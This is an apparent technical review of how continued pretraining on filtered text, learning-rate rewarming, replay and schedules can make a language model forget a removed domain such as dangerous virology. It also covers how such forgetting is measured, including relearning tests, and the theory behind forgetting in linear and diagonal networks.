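# Using learning-rate rewarming, replay and schedules to make a language model forget a removed domain

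## Continued pretraining and the aim of forgetting

Continued pretraining is the further training of an existing language model on a large body of text, using its original training objective. Developers use it to add a language, a profession's documents or a few years of news without training a new model from scratch. The standard recipes are also designed to keep the model from losing what it learned earlier.

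Here, the developer instead wants the model to forget one subject, such as dangerous virology, quickly while keeping the rest of what it knows. The developer filters that subject, called the removed domain, out of the new training text. The text that remains is called the retained text. The developer can adjust the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), how that rate changes over the run, and how much old text to replay. Nobody seems to have published a study that tunes these settings for this purpose, and most of the evidence comes from people who were trying to prevent forgetting.

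### Loss, steps and the learning rate

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The next-token loss is the average penalty for those predictions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token that actually came next and $N$ is the number of tokens. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that it gave a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 nats. A model with an average loss of 2 nats gives the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 13.5%. Researchers can compute the loss separately on any collection of text. If it rises on medical articles and stays the same on philosophy papers, the model has become worse at medicine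 in particular.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. In each step, the model predicts the tokens of one batch, often a few million of them. The training software then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. An optimizer uses the gradient to shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, written $\eta$, sets how far they move.

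The usual optimizer is AdamW, whose update for a single weight $w$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients ($\hat m$) and one of their squares ($\hat v$). It divides $\hat m$ by the square root of $\hat v$, which cancels the gradient's scale, and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients agree from step to step therefore moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ each step, while a weight whose gradients keep changing sign hardly moves. The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.0003, it shrinks each weight by 0.003% per step. Both parts of the update scale with $\eta$.

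### The usual schedule

Developers rarely hold the learning rate constant. The most common plan has a short linear warmup from zero to a peak, then a long decay along a cosine curve to a floor. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, give the two formulas that most of this literature shares. During warmup, which lasts $T_w$ steps,

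$$\eta_t = \eta_{max}\cdot\frac{t}{T_w}$$

and from there to the last step $T$,

$$\eta_t = \eta_{min} + \frac{\eta_{max}-\eta_{min}}{2}\left(\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-T_w}{T-T_w}\right)+1\right)$$

In their own runs, for example, the learning rate peaked at 3e-4 and had a floor of 3e-5. One pass over 300 billion tokens took 132,366 steps, the first 1% of which were warmup.

| Step (approx.) | Point in the schedule | Learning rate |
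|---|---|---|
| 660 | halfway through warmup | 1.5e-4 |
| 1,320 | peak | 3.0e-4 |
| 34,100 | a quarter of the decay | 2.6e-4 |
| 66,800 | half of the decay | 1.65e-4 |
| 99,600 | three quarters of the decay | 7.0e-5 |
| 132,366 | end | 3.0e-5 |

The learning-rate curve is flat at both ends. The rate stays at or below 3.7e-5 over the last tenth of the decay, so about the final 13,000 steps run close to the minimum.

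*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the standard rationale for ending a run at a low learning rate, which is that large updates early in training give way to smaller, more stable ones near convergence. Smaller steps late in a run let the loss settle because they disturb the weights less. Developers want the lowest loss they can get at release, so they normally publish the checkpoint from the end of the schedule, where the learning rate is lowest. That final rate is commonly one tenth of the peak, and many runs decay to zero.

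### Rewarming, forgetting and replay

If training continues at a final learning rate of 3e-5, each step moves the weights about a tenth as far as it did at the peak, and at a rate of zero the weights don't move at all. The standard remedy is rewarming, which means raising the learning rate, usually to near the old peak, and then decaying it a second time. Ibrahim and colleagues compared this with continuing at the final, lowest rate. The rewarmed models learned the new text clearly better, whether it was more English web data or German. The researchers also reset AdamW's running averages at the start, since a released model often comes without them.

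*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) still uses much the same recipe. It warms the learning rate up from zero over 500 steps, then lowers it to a tenth of the peak, linearly rather than with the cosine schedule Ibrahim and colleagues used.

In the same comparison, the model that stayed at the learning-rate floor forgot the least. Catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, remains a problem. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained models on successive periods of Wikipedia and code. Their method of replaying old examples recovered 5 to 37 percentage points of accuracy on old knowledge that plain continued pretraining had lost.

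In replay, the developer mixes text from the earlier training distribution into the new text. With 5% replay, one in twenty sequences in each batch comes from the old corpus. Ibrahim and colleagues keep the total number of tokens fixed, so a 100-billion-token run at 5% replay contains 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. When they rewarmed the learning rate, decayed it again and used a suitable amount of replay, their models roughly matched models trained from scratch on both corpora together.

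### Reversing the aim

In the reversed procedure, the developer starts from a released model, filters the removed domain out of a large general corpus, and continues pretraining on the retained text. If this works, the model moves towards the never-trained reference, the hypothetical model that would have resulted from training from scratch on filtered text.

Unlearning methods target the unwanted material directly, by training a finished model to do badly on it or by scrambling the model's internal activations when it comes up, whereas continued pretraining only trains on other text. Unlearning methods have a poor record once somebody can retrain the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from this work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. This is a concern for continued pretraining too, since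 the starting checkpoint already has the capability. Long training on other text might change the weights more deeply than a brief unlearning run, but at this point that is only a hope.

### What filtering from scratch achieves

The hope would be idle if the never-trained reference were not worth approaching. Here the evidence is fairly good.

In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On 868 multiple-choice questions about biology related to such threats, where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.2% and the one trained on the most strictly filtered data scored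 34.7%.

The researchers then attacked the models with adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone with access to the weights trains the model on the material the filter removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this, more than ten times what the unlearning-style safeguards withstood. This resistance was partial. EleutherAI's companion blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that all the models' scores rose under attack, but those of the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. Abilities outside biology held up, apart from slight losses on a general knowledge test under the strictest filter.

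Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 33% relative reduction on a harmful-capability test, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. In absolute terms, accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% is measured against the original margin over the 25% guessing level, which was less than nine points and so left little room for a larger fall.

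Rathi and Radford found larger effects with a finer filter, which excluded individual medical tokens from the training loss instead of dropping whole documents, as most filters do. On medical text, their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they dropped whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models.

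Two results from November 2026 qualify this. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text of a model with about a billion parameters. Training on about 100,000 tokens of PubMed articles then brought its loss on such articles down to the unfiltered model's level. This doesn't contradict the figure of 300 million, because the two figures use different measures of recovery. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers very quickly, which alone lowers the loss, whereas answering questions about virology requires specific facts.

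Marosi and Antal (2026) argue in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that models still learn part of a removed domain from the retained text. They trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs. When shown a first check, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models with normal training. They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that less data is needed to regain it as models improve. A model that forgot perfectly would match one never trained on the domain, so it would still know whatever the retained text implies. It could also use facts placed in its prompt, as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did.

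### The models that come closest to a test bed

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed a different subject, discussion of AI, to test whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. Their keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter second stage on higher-quality text. They replaced the flagged text by resampling from the rest, so the filtered and unfiltered models both trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The filtered model chose the misaligned option in 31% of the main test scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

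Those percentages measure a disposition more than knowledge, so they are little evidence of ignorance. The two models are useful here because they share an architecture, a size (again 6.9 billion parameters) and a schedule, but differ in whether their training data included the domain. The unfiltered model could serve as a starting checkpoint and the filtered one as a ready-made never-trained reference. The learning rate follows a cosine in both stages, falling from 3e-4 to 1.2e-5 in pretraining and, after rewarming, from 2.25e-4 to zero in midtraining. Any continued run from the finished models would have to rewarm the rate again.

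Training a model from scratch on filtered data is expensive, which is why a shortcut is attractive. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one model at about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs under a compute contract totaling $476,000. These models are small by current standards, and the cost recurs for every new domain and every correction to the filter. A continued run of one billion tokens uses less than a five-hundredth of the tokens of a full run, but it saves money only if the forgetting happens early. A run that needed several hundred billion tokens to remove a domain would cost nearly as much as starting over, which gives the better guarantee. The settings that govern the speed of forgetting therefore matter a great deal.

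### Two meanings of replay

In ordinary continued pretraining, replay means training again on old text of any kind, ideally a representative sample of the old corpus. When the aim is to forget one domain, replay should exclude text from that domain, because training on it again would reinforce what the model is meant to lose. Replaying retained text is still allowed and probably wise, since it helps preserve the abilities the developer wants to keep.

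Standard recipes draw replay from the old mix without filtering it, so replay can reintroduce the domain the model is meant to forget. Tice and colleagues ran some short continued-pretraining experiments on one billion tokens, half of them new synthetic documents and half replayed from midtraining. That was sensible for their purpose, but using the same recipe to make the unfiltered model forget AI discourse would train it on about 30 to 40 million tokens of AI discourse in the replay half alone, assuming such text appears there at the rate their filter flagged it. The replayed text has to go through the same filter as the new text, and even then some of the domain will get through.

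If the developer has the original corpus, the cleanest approach is to train on that corpus with the domain removed, so that the whole run replays retained text. This is impossible for many released models. *Replay on Demand* (2026) replays the same kind of data that the Nemotron model was pretrained on, but it uses a substitute for Qwen3.5, whose pretraining data are not public. If a substitute lacks other material that was in the original corpus, the model may forget that material along with the domain the developer meant to remove.

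## What counts as having forgotten a domain

A developer who trains a model on filtered text needs some way to tell how much of the removed domain has gone. The simplest measure is the rise in loss. The developer sets aside texts from the domain that the model has not trained on, computes the loss on them at the starting checkpoint, and computes it again after continued pretraining:

$$\Delta L_D = L_D^{\text{after}} - L_D^{\text{before}}$$

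A rise of 0.30 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token has fallen by about 26%. Much of any medical article is ordinary English, which makes the rise smaller than it would be on medical content alone. Rathi and Radford therefore removed documents misclassified as medical or non-medical from their test collections, then removed unrelated tokens from the documents they kept.

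### The gap closed

A rise of 0.30 nats could mean near-total ignorance or a small dent. The never-trained reference supplies the missing scale. The gap closed is the rise in loss divided by the distance to that reference:

$$G = \frac{L_D^{\text{after}} - L_D^{\text{before}}}{L_D^{\text{ref}} - L_D^{\text{before}}}$$

In an invented example, the starting checkpoint has a loss of 2.00 on virology texts, the never-trained reference has 2.50, and the model has 2.30 after continued pretraining. The run has closed 0.30/0.50, or 60%, of the gap. A value above 100% means that the model does worse on virology than one never trained on it, which points to damage or suppression. Unlearning researchers commonly use the same standard. For instance, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without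 the deleted data.

There is some evidence that continued pretraining moves a model towards such a reference. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) trained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on general web text, then switched them to a second, knowledge-heavy corpus. They also trained two comparison models with the same learning-rate schedule, one on web text throughout and the other on the second corpus from the start. After the switch, the continued model's loss moved away from that of the first comparison model and towards that of the second. The researchers extrapolate from this and expect it to reach the second model's loss as the number of steps goes to infinity. Their two corpora also differed in far more than one missing subject.

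The reference model and the continued model should both finish learning-rate decay before they are compared. Loss drops quickly during decay, so measuring a model while its learning rate is still high overstates how much of the domain the released model will have forgotten.

### Selectivity

A model can also lose virology by getting worse at everything. Selectivity is the rise in loss on the removed domain minus the rise on retained text:

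$$S = \Delta L_D - \Delta L_R$$

If the loss on retained text rose from 2.40 to 2.50 in the invented example, selectivity is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 nats. A model that had deteriorated equally on removed and retained text would score zero. Retained loss is a fairly crude measure of damage because it is an average, and benchmark scores show damage that the average hides.

Measured selectivity depends on which retained texts the developer picks. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the billion-parameter model trained from scratch without medical documents had a loss 1.27 higher than the unfiltered model on the correct answers to medical questions, 0.44 higher on biology questions, and only 0.03 higher on general questions. A model that never learned medicine apparently also knows less biology. It therefore makes sense to compute selectivity separately for neighboring and distant subjects, and to judge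 the neighboring ones against a model never trained on the removed domain, since even filtering from scratch doesn't fully preserve biology knowledge.

### The unfiltered control run

Loss on old text can rise even when the training text hasn't changed. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) continued training a 410-million-parameter model on the Pile, the large mixed corpus it had already been trained on, and its loss on the Pile rose when they rewarmed the learning rate.

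Ibrahim and colleagues measured this in 2024. With a peak learning rate of 3e-4, loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.10 when training continued on the Pile, and by as much as 0.35 when it continued on SlimPajama, another English corpus. With a peak of 6e-4, the maximum rises were 0.20 and 0.45. Doubling the learning rate therefore added 0.10 to the apparent forgetting, even when the training corpus hadn't changed. The gap between the two corpora, which the change of text could explain, stayed at 0.25. These are rounded maxima from single runs and may fall at different steps, so the exact match could be luck. Still, anyone looking only at the SlimPajama runs would have concluded that the higher rate caused more forgetting of the Pile in particular.

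The remedy is a second run from the same checkpoint, with the same schedule, optimizer settings and number of tokens, on unfiltered text. Only the difference between the two runs is due to the filter. Here is the invented example again, now with a control run and a second measurement after the learning rate has decayed:

| | Start | Filtered run, high rate | Control run, high rate | Filtered run, after decay | Control run, after decay |
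|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on removed domain | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.12 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Loss on retained text | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

At the high learning rate, the rise on the removed domain is 0.30 in the filtered run and 0.12 in the control run, so the schedule alone accounts for 40% of the apparent forgetting and the filter for the other 0.18. After decay, the rise in the filtered run falls to 0.20, and the share of the gap closed falls from 60% to 40%. The filter's effect never reversed, because the difference between the runs grew from 0.18 to 0.22. Without the control run, the drop would make it look as if the model had relearned some virology without reading any.

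Part of that 0.22 comes from the control run continuing to learn virology, since its loss ended below the starting level. A developer needs both the difference between runs, which measures the filter's effect, and the gap closed, which measures how far the model is from ignorance of virology.

A control run takes as much compute as the run it checks. Without one, the developer can use selectivity instead, with the retained text as the comparison group. Economists call this design difference-in-differences, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies it to estimate how much a language model memorizes from its training examples. The design assumes parallel trends, which here means that the schedule alone would have raised the loss equally on the removed and the retained text. A result from Gupta and colleagues mildly supports this assumption. When they continued training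 on the Pile, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the Pile and on SlimPajama rose and fell together in a linear relationship. But those two corpora are broad and overlap, and a rare specialist subject may well be more fragile than general text. If it is, a developer relying on selectivity would attribute damage to the filter that the schedule caused.

The two runs will also differ partly by chance. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, set a margin in advance within which two models would count as behaving alike. Models with identical training histories but different random seeds differed by more than that margin. Repeating the control run with another seed would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

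### Hidden and erased knowledge

All of these measures are based on the model's outputs. When some knowledge no longer shows in the outputs, the model may still store it (hidden knowledge) or may not (erased knowledge). The distinction matters most when other people have access to the weights, because they may be able to recover hidden knowledge with little effort. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that accuracy and perplexity can't distinguish hidden from erased knowledge, because small weight changes near the output can ruin both scores while leaving the features inside the model intact.

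A model can store much more knowledge than its answers show. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one task and then on another. Within 150 steps of the second task, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the first task's data, and it scored nearly 100% on the other half. Even at the end of the second task, the same retraining restored accuracy to 96%. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines facts that a model had learned but could no longer produce in answer to any question. Statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them.

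### Forgetting that partly undoes itself

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to track hiding and erasure separately. They wrote biographies of fictitious people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer, and randomly split the possible values of each attribute into two halves. They used one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 people in set B. They trained a small transformer on both sets until it recalled every fact, then trained it on 500 new people without replay.

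When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of all the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers all came from B's half, B was largely unaffected at first, but recall of A collapsed within about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts. Recall of A then partly recovered, although nothing from A reappeared in training, before declining slowly and permanently. In a version of the model with the usual feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53%, climbed back to 93% and eventually declined to 75%.

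In the main model, recall of A was 12% at its lowest point. But when only the answers in A's half were ranked, the correct one still came first for 86% of the facts. The model could still distinguish the old facts, but it was ranking answers from the other half above the correct ones.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a much smaller network that looks up an answer from a key, which stands for the person and the attribute in question. Every key has a part in common with all the others and a part of its own:

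$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the shared direction, $e_i$ belongs to fact $i$ alone, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. The first layer turns each key into a hidden state $h$, the network's internal representation of the fact. Training on new facts changes that layer, and the old hidden states move with it:

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

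where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old representations shift together. If every new answer lies in B's half, the shift favors that half whatever the question, and the facts of A lose. Their positions relative to one another hardly change, which is why the ranking within A's half survives.

The recovery comes from normalization, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less for the part that identifies the individual fact. Early on, this helps the model with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift obscures their correct answers too, so further training shrinks the shift and the old facts become readable again. With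 normalization removed from the small network, A never came back. Meanwhile, each old fact also drifts slightly in its own direction. Nothing reverses that drift, and it causes the final erosion.

A direct test in the transformer supported the explanation. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

The researchers then tried OLMo 2 1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, which correctly recalled 87% of the 422 old facts it was tested on. One set of new facts gave invented people arbitrary employers and cities, and the other paired real products with their manufacturers. At two points in training, the researchers also removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix and tested the edited model.

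| New facts | Training step | Recall of old facts | Recall after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

With invented people, recall fell and then partly recovered. With real products it kept falling, although the edit shows that much of the knowledge the model could no longer recall was still there. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the product names, which hint at the kind of company that makes them. The common shift therefore stays useful, so training does not push the model to undo it.

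Across the learning rates and batch sizes tested in the transformer, the low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but always when the model recalled 36 to 44% of the new facts. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, and part of that collapse reversed once the model had learned the new facts. Some of the extra knowledge that a high rate appears to erase is therefore only hidden.

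### Judging a schedule at one moment

Comparing two runs that differ only in peak learning rate can mislead a developer who checks them at a single early checkpoint. The run with the higher rate may do worse on the removed domain because of a drop that more training on the same text would partly undo. Sparse checkpoints can also miss the low point. In Zhou's runs, a coarse set of checkpoints put it at step 250, but denser sampling found it around steps 75 to 125, where the measured trace of the old facts was only about a third as large.

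We can only infer how far the biography results carry over to filtered web text. Retained text rarely uses the vocabulary of virology, so early training could make all of those terms less likely at once and hide the whole domain. But the model already predicts most retained text well, which leaves less shared error to drive such a shift. General text is also full of regularities, like the product names, so a shift that did occur might persist and keep the domain hidden, with no recovery to reveal it. Palit and colleagues expect recovery to be weaker on real data, and they tested only one pretrained language model.

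*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to filtering, because the new data were the old data with something removed. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules, and continued training on sequences that followed the remaining rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted patterns. But when a deleted pattern appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers found a similar delay when they continued training a bilingual model in one language. By analogy, a model that no longer writes about virology might still follow a virology paper in its prompt.

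The time a model took to stop producing the deleted patterns was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time it took to lose the underlying representations was inversely proportional to the square of the rate. So a high rate can temporarily hide knowledge more deeply, as in the biographies, and can also erase it faster. You can't tell from a single loss value which of these produced it.

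### The relearning test

To find out what a model still stores, the developer can train it briefly on some text from the removed domain and measure how fast it relearns that domain. Earlier learning does speed up relearning, but sometimes only modestly. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had lost German got back to 70% accuracy in it with 12.8 to 14.3% fewer steps than comparison models.

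Zhou measured the same effect for single facts by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model a set of invented facts. For a matched set, the model saw the same names, answers and sentence forms but never the link between them. After training on about 3,000 unrelated facts, the model relearned the original facts faster than it learned the matched ones, and in about 18% fewer updates than it needed for facts it had never seen. Most of this advantage appeared in the first few updates, and it had nearly vanished by the sixteenth. A relearning test therefore has to be short, since any model will learn the domain if given enough text from it, even if it had never known it.

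The same relearning test has to be run on the reference model that was never trained on the domain. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on medical articles so quickly that they could be mistaken for models with hidden medical knowledge, though they had seen hardly any in training. It also helps to score the model on facts absent from the relearning text, as Zheng and colleagues did with their two halves, since improvement on those facts is less likely to be new learning.

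Recovery goes up and down during relearning, so Yoon and colleagues give every model the same number of steps, test it at each step and report the maximum. They also found that text on a different subject can revive unlearned facts if it has the same form. After a model had unlearned some authors' names, training on similarly worded questions about other authors brought the names back. Training on such text could be a useful second test here, because the text contains no facts from the removed domain.

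Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn the whole relearning curve into one number. They add up the excess loss over $K$ relearning steps:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(L_D(t) - L_D^{*}\right)$$

where $L_D(t)$ is the loss after $t$ steps and $L_D^{*}$ is the loss of a model fully trained on the domain. Tran and Woo try to make this delay as long as possible. For a model that is supposed to be ignorant, the reference's delay is a better target, because a model with general damage would relearn slowly too. The sum also depends on where the loss starts, so the comparison is cleanest between models that begin at about the same level. If a continued run has closed the whole gap and then relearns virology in half the tokens the reference needs, a good part of the virology was still in its weights.

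## How training on other text overwrites a domain, and which models forget most

Training on retained text changes the weights to lower the loss on that text. Because the text contains nothing that contradicts virology, the model gets worse at virology only if those changes also happen to damage what it had learned about the subject. In linear regression, the simplest kind of model, we can work out exactly when that happens, and the removed domain usually survives.

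### What a linear model keeps

A linear model multiplies each number in an input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, written $w^\top x$. If the correct answer is $y$ and the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent on one example is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,(w^\top x-y)\,x$$

Each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its input. Training on retained data, however long it lasts, can therefore move the weights only in directions spanned by the retained inputs, and it leaves them unchanged in every direction perpendicular to those inputs.

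An overparameterized model has more weights than training examples, so many weight settings fit the data perfectly. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the fact that gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. For a run on retained data, this gives

$$w_{\text{after}} = (I-P_R)\,w_{\text{before}} + P_R\,w_R$$

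Here $P_R$ projects a vector onto the directions that the retained inputs occupy, $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and $w_R$ is any weight setting that fits the retained data. The first term keeps the old weights in all other directions. The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula, so as long as it is low enough for training to converge, a higher rate only leads to the same weights in fewer steps.

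An invented model has two weights, $w=(3,2)$. The removed domain is the single input $(0,1)$, whose correct answer is 2, so the model starts with no error on it. The developer continues training the model on one retained example. The reference model, which has never trained on the removed domain, learns the same example from zero weights.

| Retained input | Correct answer | Weights after training | Answer on removed domain | Reference's answer | Gap closed |
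|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 4 | (4,2) | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| (1,1) | 5 | (3,2) | 2 | 2.5 | 0% |
| (1,1) | 7 | (4,3) | 3 | 3.5 | 44% |

The input $(1,0)$ is perpendicular to the removed domain, so learning a new answer for it causes no forgetting. The input $(1,1)$ overlaps with the removed domain, but if its answer is 5, the model is already right and training changes nothing. Forgetting requires both overlap and error, as when the answer to $(1,1)$ is 7. Each step shrinks that error by a fifth at a learning rate of 0.1 and by four fifths at 0.4, but both runs end with the weights at $(4,3)$.

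Evron and colleagues prove a general version for two tasks learned one after the other, assuming that some weight setting fits both. Learning the second task is guaranteed not to harm the first, whatever the correct answers are, only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. With inputs and weights scaled to a length of at most 1, the squared error on the first task can reach $\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$. That is 0.03 at 10 or 80 degrees and 0.25 at 45 degrees, so forgetting can be worst when the subjects are moderately related. Having more parameters can also reduce forgetting. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) describes a linear model that learns a task and then a randomly rotated copy of it. With enough parameters, the model does well on both because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular.

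### Why plain fine-tuning fails to unlearn

A released language model learned the removed domain and the retained text together, which makes forgetting harder still. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) analyze this case in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*. They assume that one noiseless linear rule produced all the answers, that the model has more weights than examples, and that the original training reached zero error on all the data. The developer then fine-tunes on some or all of the retained data, hoping the model will forget the removed domain.

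The first theorem assumes that the retained and removed data have no features in common, so any input coordinate that is nonzero in one set is zero throughout the other. The second theorem allows shared features. Regardless of how many features the two sets share, the fine-tuned model's error on the removed data is exactly zero, whereas a model retrained without those data generally makes errors on them. The original model already fits the retained data, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and leaves the weights unchanged.

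Ding and colleagues also tested forgetting one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A network retrained without that class misclassified all the images in it, while the fine-tuned network misclassified only 8.36%. Accuracy on the remaining classes was nearly the same, at 94.4% after fine-tuning and 94.8% after retraining. Fine-tuning took about 3% of the retraining time, so the test doesn't show what a much longer run would have done. Still, 8% is more than the zero that the theorem would predict, so real networks evidently break some of its assumptions.

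### When domains compete for the same weights

The assumption that fits language models worst is zero error. Even a good model has a substantial loss on its own training text, because nobody can predict every next word. By the end of pretraining, the gradient of the average loss may be close to zero, but the gradients for individual domains need not be. They only have to cancel out. If the removed domain made up a fraction $p$ of the training text, then

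$$p\,g_D+(1-p)\,g_R\approx 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad -g_R\approx\frac{p}{1-p}\,g_D$$

where $g_D$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the loss on the removed domain and on the retained text. Gradient descent on retained text moves the weights along $-g_R$. According to the second equation, this is the direction in which the loss on the removed domain rises fastest. Taking virology out of the mix removes one side of a balance, and the model starts getting worse at virology with the first step, though nothing in the text contradicts it. An unfiltered control run keeps both sides and has no such drift.

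If the domain was 9% of the mix, about the share that Tice and colleagues' filter flagged, $-g_R$ is about a tenth as long as $g_D$. If the domain was 0.1% of the mix, $-g_R$ is a thousandth as long. The drift also stops once the model reaches the best compromise for the retained text alone, and that compromise may still include a good deal of virology.

This algebra applies to an idealized model whose weights have stopped changing, and no experiment described below tests it. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, which changes the direction of the update, and a real run ends before the gradients cancel exactly. Still, the argument suggests that forgetting is more likely in models whose domains compete for the same weights. The linear model of Ding and colleagues had no such competition, since each gradient was zero separately.

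### How large steps discard unneeded features

A linear model reaches the same solution at any workable learning rate, but this stops being true when weights multiply each other, as they do in every deep network. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, show this with a diagonal network, in which the effective weight of each feature is a product $u_iv_i$. The network had 100 features. The pretrained version used features 23 to 66, and the new task needed features 0 to 45. There were too few new data to determine all the weights, so the network could fit the data with or without its old features.

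Both small and large training steps brought the network's error on the new task to almost zero. The network stayed close to its pretrained features with small steps, but with large steps it lost much of what it had in features 46 to 66, which the new task didn't need.

A little algebra shows how the step size comes in. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the product $uv$ for one feature. A step turns $u$ into $u'=u-\eta g v$ and $v$ into $v'=v-\eta g u$. Squaring and subtracting gives

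$$u'^2-v'^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-v^2)$$

Diagonal networks with a large imbalance between $u^2$ and $v^2$ tend to stay near their starting features, while those with a small imbalance tend towards solutions with few features. How much each step shrinks the imbalance depends on the square of the learning rate. Suppose the noise from small batches keeps $g$ at about 1. Then 90% of the imbalance is left after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, but only 37% after 100 steps at 0.1, although the learning rates add up to 10 in both runs. This agrees with earlier theory, cited by Rofin and colleagues, in which large steps weaken the influence of the starting weights.

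The gradient $g$ for a feature is proportional to that feature's values in the new data, so a feature that never occurs there has zero gradient and won't change at any learning rate. This limit matters a lot for filtered text. The features that the network dropped must have been present in the new inputs but useless for the answers. By analogy, large steps could remove whatever a model uses for virology that is also active on other text but useless there. Anything active only on virology would survive, as in the linear model.

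### The same effect in language models

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned four public language models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on dialogues from Anthropic-HH, a collection used to train helpful and harmless assistants. They used a range of learning rates, held constant after a warmup, and compared checkpoints that had reached the same training loss on the dialogues. In all four models, checkpoints trained at higher learning rates had forgotten more, as measured by lower scores on six tests of general ability.

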